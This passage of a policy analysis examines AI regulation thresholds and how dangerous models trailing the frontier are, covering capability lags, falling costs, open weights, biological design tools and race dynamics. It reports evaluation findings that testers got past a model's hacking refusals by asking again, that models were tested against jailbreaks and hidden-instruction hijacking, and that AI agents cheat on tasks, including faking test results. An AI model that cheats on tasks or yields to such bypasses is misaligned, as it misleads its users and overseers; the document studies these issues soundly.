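Microsoft's chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although Microsoft was already training very large models. The chip designer Nvidia did sign. The accord has no threshold that would automatically bring in another company, so it does not specify what Cohere, Magic or any other trailing developer should do. It leaves open the possibility of making its four steps law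 later, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### Lighter rules for "similarly safe or safer" models

Even above 10^25 operations, the EU's Code reduces some duties for models that are no more dangerous than an existing one. This is an official version of the reference-model argument, and it works separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or hacking. To use it, a developer has to:

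1. Choose a reference model. It must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received the report.
2. Show that it knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.
3. Confirm that it has no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.
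4. Look for ways in which its own model could cause harm that the reference model could not, and find none that matter.
5. Run light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific danger. Its model must score no higher on any of them, apart from negligible errors or small gains that don't add to the risk.
6. Check that no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

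The developer also has to leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know and justify its reasoning in a report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the same six-month rule applies as in METR's sample policy.

In return, the developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give independent researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it. It still needs a safety framework, a risk assessment and an incident system.

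These savings are an odd choice, because they mostly remove outside scrutiny. A company that argues from a comparison between two models could get it wrong in its own favour, so an outside check would be especially useful.

Trailing developers will also have trouble with step 2. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A leading company meets this condition easily. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the comparison for Sonnet. A small developer with only one model has no other model of its own to compare it with, and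 OpenAI will not share the parameters of GPT-6 Astra.

An open-weight model would be a better choice. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old enough for step 1. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's telecoms regulator put its training at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's line. Anyone can download its parameters, but Meta has not released the training data, so a developer would have to argue that it knows enough without the data and leave a wider margin. The developer's own model would then have to score no higher than a 2024 model on general benchmarks. Small models now beat the leading models of 2024 at mathematics and programming, so a company that passes this test may not have a competitive product.

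Small companies get some further relief whether or not they have a reference model. They can write a less detailed report, put one board member in charge instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The Code also allows exemptions from some reporting duties. But a small company must still do the risk assessment, and it may not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

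Trailing developers may gain more from a separate exemption in the Code, whose security rules do not apply to a model weaker than one that anyone can download. METR's sample policy contains a matching exemption.

### Two developers under the law

Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

Take an invented European company called Wren, which trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10^22 operations, below every threshold in the table. Wren uses the model for a customer-service chatbot and a tool that sorts job applications. It must:

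- tell customers that they are talking to an AI system;
- avoid the nine banned practices;
- meet the EU's high-risk rules for the recruitment tool by December 2, 2027, including risk management, good data and human oversight;
- follow ordinary consumer, privacy and discrimination law wherever it sells.

None of this involves pathogens or hacking, which seems right for a model of this size. If Wren trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, the training would take 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Wren would then also need the documentation the EU requires, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but it still wouldn't need to run catastrophic-risk tests.

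Heron, also invented, has 200 staff and a turnover of €45 million. It trains a model with 120 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. This is more than twice the EU's threshold and less than a quarter of California's. Heron has signed the Code and plans to release the model on June 1, 2027, without publishing its weights. Besides the duties that Wren would have with its larger model, it must:

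- notify the Commission that the model is over the line, and finalise a safety framework within four weeks of that, and by May 18 at the latest;
- define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached;
- assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation;
- hire qualified outside evaluators, unless it can use the reference-model rule or an early search finds nobody;
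- add safeguards, or hold the model back, if any of the risks is unacceptable;
- give the AI Office a report by the day of release;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A death, for example, has a deadline of 10 days.

Heron has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Even if its next model used five times as much computation and passed 10^26 operations, Heron would have only California's lighter duties, because its revenue is far below $500 million.

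For Heron, "legal duties alone" therefore means something close to a full scaling policy. As long as it sells in Europe, it would avoid very little under the fourth proposal. The argument from cost is also weaker for a company like this. If each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training run takes 15 million chip-hours and costs about $30 million. A basic safety programme at $2 million a year would add about 7%.

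If Heron sold the same model only in the United States, it would have no catastrophic-risk duties. European and American legislators have set different thresholds for these duties, so a developer can't rely on the law alone to judge whether its model is dangerous.

### Models that fall below the line

Computation is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it measures the operations used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Magic made its training 24 times more efficient between July and September 2026. If that gain holds for larger models, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations in July would take about 4 × 10^24 in September. A model with the same abilities would have gone from above California's threshold to below the EU's. Digital Magazin reports that lawyers are already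 debating this weakness.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They suggested raising the number, adding capability tests, or giving companies a quick way to contest their classification. Raising the number would help companies like Heron but would exclude more efficient models. Capability tests would deal with both problems and bring the law much closer to the light tests in METR's template.

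Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap. The student model can pick up many of the stronger model's skills with a small fraction of the computation. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026), but if a student learns from another company's model, the computation used to train that model doesn't count toward the student's total. New York's legislators addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

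Companies that fine-tune someone else's model also mostly avoid the duties of a model developer. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a company generally takes on those duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro to draft contracts would take a tiny fraction of that. Exempting that work is sensible, but the rule would treat a company that trained the same model on virology papers or hacking tools the same way.

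Specialised models can fall below the EU's compute threshold or outside the general-purpose category. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. It is also doubtful whether a model trained only on DNA counts as general-purpose.

Revenue is an even worse proxy for danger. It shows roughly what a company can afford, so it makes sense to use it to decide how much paperwork to demand. But a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it has sold anything. Under SB 53 it would have to publish a short report about that model but would not need a safety framework.

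Legislators have left some room to correct these errors. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The European Commission can already classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. But regulators first have to notice such a model, and they may be looking elsewhere. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI urged them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A new classification also can't recall weights that a small laboratory has already published.

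## How dangerous a model behind the frontier can be

People who disagree about what trailing developers should promise often also disagree about the more basic question of how dangerous a model remains once better ones exist.

A model behind the frontier is safe while the frontier models are harmless. If the best general model can't guide a beginner through making a pathogen, a weaker one almost certainly can't either. Once the leading models gain that ability, though, a model L months behind will gain it L months later, even if its developer has promised to stay that far behind.

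For each danger, then, one has to know how long the lag is and whether the leading models have already crossed the threshold.

### How far behind the trailing models are

Most published estimates of the lag behind the frontier compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. The estimated lag ranges from about four to eight months.

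Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which that model could plausibly have matched the best closed model. The average gap was four months. Because benchmark scores are noisy, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the data, and they used a generous standard, counting a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required its actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

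CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of completing the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of completing a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. It should complete about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

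CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months. CAISI's figure is more credible, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but on CAISI's private programming test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Edwards and Emberson also warn that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, so their own estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

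For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. But in October, Barry found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. He used a different index, but closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April, which open-weight developers then had to match.

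Other researchers measure the length of the tasks a model can do by how long they take a human. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, in The Decoder, describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate for general tasks by Firefox maker Mozilla, which advocates open models.

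| Estimate | Area | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

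Mozilla also calculated that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, because the frontier has sped up since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. A four-month lag also means a bigger difference in ability when the frontier moves faster.

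On some measures there is no lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. A week later, government testers found Kimi K3 far behind at hacking. These results can both be right because they measure different skills, but only the hacking result has much to do with catastrophe.

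Smaller developers can be much further behind the frontier than Moonshot or Z.ai. In April 2024, Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 on the Epoch index, while the GPT-4 model released 13 months earlier scored 126. But a small company that fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro is only as far behind as Moonshot.

Anyone planning defences should use the shorter estimates of the lag. If defenders prepare for a four-month lag and it turns out to be eight, they lose very little, but the opposite mistake leaves them exposed for four months.

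### Falling costs and distillation

Once an AI capability exists, its cost falls very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

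The decline is steepest at the start, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year after two years. Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work that found 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold for another. Even at 3.2-fold, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $31 in a year.

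Low prices matter most to attackers who can fail and try again. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give an attacker a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that one attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so at that price 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. If prices fell at Roodman and Bye's rate, the same attempts would cost less than $80 a year later. A real company might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, but an attacker with many targets can move on to the next company.

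Cheap computation also makes the same model more capable. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could do hacking tasks that take an expert about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take more than ten hours with ten million. A developer that tests its model on a small budget could miss an ability that many criminals will be able to afford to use a year later.

These figures concern the cost of running a model. Distillation lowers the cost of building one, and how far a developer that relies on it lags behind the leader depends partly on how soon it can access the leader's newest model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese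 models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so uneven. A student model learns best what appears most often in its teacher's outputs. If a leading company's safeguards block requests to build exploits, the student gets few examples of that skill and many of good web pages. This is speculative, but if it's right, safeguards on the leading models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to trailing ones, and a distilled model's general scores overstate how dangerous it is.

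### Which thresholds the leading models have crossed

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated network attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building exploits. By July, four publicly released closed models had also finished the attack, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI.

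With a lag of four to eight months, trailing models should have reached this threshold between August and December. Kimi K3 reached it in July, although on average it still performed well below Mythos Preview. The average lag compares models' usual performance, but a model can cross a threshold in a single lucky run. A developer that uses the average lag to predict when its model will first do something dangerous will therefore tend to predict too late a date.

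Biology is harder to judge. Anthropic's policy has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

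A model four to eight months behind Opus 5.5 would reach the lower threshold between January and May 2027. But Anthropic already took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

| Leading model | What it reached | Date | A model 4 to 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Possibly the lower biological threshold | May 2025 | September 2025 to January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A complete simulated network attack | April 2026 | August to December 2026 |
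| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower biological threshold, as Anthropic treats it | September 2026 | January to May 2027 |
| None by November 2026 | Higher biological threshold | – | March 2027 at the earliest |

The best trailing models may therefore have crossed the lower biological threshold a year ago, or they may not cross it until spring. They passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability long ago. Opus 4 scores 143 on the Epoch index. An open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba scored 146 two months after Opus 4 came out, although the margins of error overlap, and Kimi K2.6 reached 152 in April 2026.

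Public tests don't establish how dangerous trailing models are. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. A developer such as Moonshot may well have the world's most capable freely available biology assistant without anyone having published a proper test of it.

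### What the models have helped people do

The best evidence on biology comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants then attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

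Almost nobody completed the core tasks, with four people succeeding in the AI group and five in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the internet group), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The trial's result is reassuring, more so about trailing models than leading ones. The participants used the AI of mid-2025. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. So the trial tested roughly what the best open-weight models could do in the spring of 2026, though trailing models have improved since then.

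The trial would also probably have missed a moderate effect. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a study of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. And it tested novices, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one or two difficult steps.

The result also shows how misleading written tests can be. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but a novice using such a model still has to do the physical lab work. A high score on a biology benchmark therefore gives a developer behind the frontier good reason to investigate, but doesn't show that its model is dangerous.

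Hackers work entirely on computers, so good results on hacking tests carry over more directly to real systems. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave this task to GLM-5.3. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

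Firefox has more than 200 million users and a professional security team, so this result is much stronger evidence than the attack on a badly defended imaginary company. It came from a controlled test in which nobody was attacked, but GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier at the time.

### Weaker models, weaker safeguards

A less capable model can be easier to misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks they gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did.

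GLM-5.2 did well at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker tricks a model into following instructions hidden in an email or document. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, and it held out longer against custom-made attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American ones. So trailing developers can build decent protections when they try. Protection against hijacking helps the developer's customers, which may be why Z.ai did better at it than at refusing dangerous work.

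DeepSeek V4 Pro did refuse some of AISI's hacking tasks. The testers got round this by asking again a few times.

Models can also misbehave without a malicious user. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
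| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models cheated least, so a developer can't assume that a weaker model will be better behaved. But the amount of cheating differed almost eightfold between the two Google models, one of which, Gemini 3.8 Flash, belongs to Google's cheaper line. Companies probably put more effort into the behaviour of their flagship models. If so, a trailing developer could fix much of the cheating without getting closer to the frontier.

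Cheating by a weak agent is mostly a product problem. An agent that fakes a test result can cost a customer money or break a hospital's software, but it is unlikely to take over the world. For now, low ability probably limits the harm a model can do on its own initiative. It limits the harm much less when a skilled person directs the model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The previous tests measured models as their developers supplied them, but users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals or retrain it on hacking tools. AISI's testing probably slightly underestimated what the open-weight models can do, because the testers made no special effort to improve them, and people who want to misuse a model may try harder.

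An open-weight developer can't take a release back, so its pre-release tests have to allow for better tools and larger computing budgets later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, which left little time to act on a finding that a model can attack weakly defended networks. According to TechInformed, Moonshot did release the weights.

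Hardware limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Most users therefore have to go through a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below.

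The need for a computing cluster doesn't last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. So a capability might appear first in closed models, then reach anyone who can rent a cluster after four to eight months, and anyone with a good gaming computer after about a year. Nobody can monitor its use at that last stage.

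Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can study it in ways a closed model doesn't allow. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

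Papadatos's argument is more convincing for organisations that are slow to update, while Delangue's is stronger for software companies, which can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws. The patch-gap study supports this, since its remedy is to ship fixes faster, which Mozilla can do but a small hospital with old equipment can't.

### Biological design tools

The lags above don't apply to specialised biology models, which barely register in general rankings.

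In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team made and tested roughly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses don't infect people and may be useful against resistant bacteria. But the experiment showed that a model with little or no general ability can design a working virus.

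The Arc Institute and its partners left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data so that it would be bad at designing them. But they also published the weights, so others could train the model on the missing data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans recovered some of the missing ability. Others could similarly reverse Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

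Design tools and chatbots are dangerous in the hands of different people. A beginner would not know what to ask Evo 2 for, and would still have to make the virus, which almost nobody in Hong's trial could do even with help. A more likely user is a trained biologist who wants something that doesn't exist in nature. There are far fewer such people, but they could do more damage. General models may narrow this difference over time by running the design tools for beginners.

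### Does one more model add any risk?

Trailing developers often argue that their model makes no difference because attackers can already get something just as good. This argument is about marginal risk, which is the risk with the model in the world minus the risk without it.

The argument is sound for many developers. A company that sells access to a closed model adds almost nothing to what a hacker can do if the model is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in general and at hacking. Even if such a company spent its whole safety budget on preventing cyberattacks, hackers would keep using Kimi.

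The argument fails when the existing model is harder to misuse. OpenAI faced this problem when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned copies of the model to be as harmful as possible and found that, overall, they performed below o3, its own closed model. That was a good test of ability, and far more than most trailing developers do. But o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, behind safeguards. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 harmful requests. An equally capable open-weight model with no working safeguards would then give 20 times as much harmful help for the same number of requests. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, which is a fairer comparison.

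The comparison also has to cover the particular danger being assessed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was close to the best American models on mathematics problems, on which nearly every model scored above 95%. On the exploit-building test it scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview. A new open-weight model that matched the two models on mathematics and Mythos Preview on exploits would add a great deal of risk, but comparing mathematics scores would not reveal it.

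In June 2026, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to the leaders, arguing that there is little point in restricting Mythos if freely available models have nearly caught up. The evidence at the time did not quite support this. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model best at hacking that month, got to step 11 of the simulated attack on average, half as far as Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore still kept a real advantage from criminals, though perhaps for only a few months.

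Two companies that are each about to publish a dangerous model can both point to the other's planned release and conclude that their own adds no danger. Both are right about the marginal effect, but together they create a danger that would not exist if both had waited. A developer can avoid this by comparing its model only with those already available, not with releases it expects.

Even then, the first open-weight developer to reach a dangerous level can't use the argument. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the models that matched it at hacking were closed, so an attacker who wanted that ability without anyone watching had nowhere else to get it. That release is the only reason developers who later release similar models can fairly say that they add little.

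## What each commitment does to competition

A trailing developer can also raise the risk from other companies' models. If its product is nearly as good as the leaders' and much cheaper, the leaders may cut back on safety work to stay ahead of it. A commitment that holds the developer back might then slow a dangerous race, but it would also weaken a competitor, which would benefit the leaders most.

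### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure as a race between n teams to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

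A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI first, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival winning, so it gains εse/μ. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those happen with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is at least en.

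If μ = 2 and e = 1, four teams will each choose s = 2/4, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 33%, and with two it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
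|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Adding teams then makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

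More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If a team knows a rival is close behind, it can't be very cautious without risking its lead.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends only on its capability lead, Δ, over the team in second place. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level of s − Δ, which is also its pay-off. If it lets the leader win, its pay-off is s(1 − e). Overtaking gives the higher pay-off whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't go above that level without losing the race.

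Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.8, 1.5 and 0.6, and e = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Nothing changes if the team at 0.6 drops out, but if the team at 1.5 does, the gap grows to 1.2 and the leader can choose complete safety and still win. In this model, a promise to stay behind is very valuable from a company in second place and worthless from one that everybody already knows is far behind. Microsoft had the money to reach the front, so it could have made a difference by keeping to its plan of trailing, while the Allen Institute could not have.

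A leading developer that can see it is far ahead has less reason to hurry, so the result on knowledge is not a good reason for weak developers to hide their test scores either.

### Where the model fits a developer that isn't trying to win

The pay-offs fit such a developer if its enmity is set close to zero. It is content for someone else to build the most powerful AI, so it has nothing to gain by skimping on safety to build it first. This assumption seems right for a non-profit research group, but less so for a start-up whose investors hope it will catch up. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, and mention letting it differ between teams as a possible refinement.

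Other assumptions in the model fit the AI industry badly. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were dangerous without winning. It assumes that losing teams earn nothing from their own work, but a company can do good business with the tenth-best AI model. It also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others', but followers learn a great deal from the leaders.

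Safety work also delays a weak developer less. It can check that its AI model is harmless with a few days of light tests, so it doesn't face the trade-off between safety and speed that the model of competition depends on. It starts to face that trade-off when its AI models approach a dangerous level of capability.

### How followers put pressure on leaders

A follower can affect the leaders without ever threatening to win, because it can take their customers.

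Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model that earns $250 million a month until somebody offers a cheap substitute, and very little afterwards. If the substitute takes eight months to arrive, the leader makes a profit of $1 billion. If it takes four, the leader only breaks even. Now suppose the leader spends six extra weeks on safety tests before release, and the substitute still arrives on the same date. The delay costs about $350 million in sales. The leader still makes a profit in the first case, but it makes a loss in the second.

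Copying shortens the profitable period. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about seven months behind American ones, counted from public releases. It cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that the American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should have produced a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closed about half of that gap. Followers also save money by waiting, because leaders pay a premium for new datasets and training environments that suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply a few months later.

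But a follower that copies a leader's models has to wait for the leader to release them. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. In the example above, the substitute would then also arrive six weeks late, and the leader would lose much less by being careful. A leader that delays risks losing more to rivals that can build an equally good model on their own, most of which are other leaders.

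There is good evidence that leaders feel pressure from at least some competitors. In a July 2026 letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies described every company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has also said since February that it will delay a potentially catastrophic model only while it believes it has a significant lead, so any developer that catches up releases Anthropic from that promise. This rule is close to the one in the race model, where the leader's caution depends on its lead over the next developer.

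It is much less clear that trailing developers are responsible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a leading company's closest rival is usually another leader. None of these cases shows a company shortening its tests because of a cheap open-weight model.

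Leaders also have room for some caution. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, which Amodei thought had probably used up a large part of its lead. Its shares rose by about 7% when a later six-week training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

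A developer also puts competitive pressure on others, but one that trails the frontier does much less to speed up the field than one that leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead induces others to race.

### The case for strong followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, there is no race if there is only one team. They suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. But the model leaves out what the winner does with its AI. A company with the only highly capable system could charge whatever it liked, cut off customers it disagreed with, or use the system to gain political power. People who worry about this want capable followers because such followers make it harder for a leader to get its way, which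 is the same reason others fear them.

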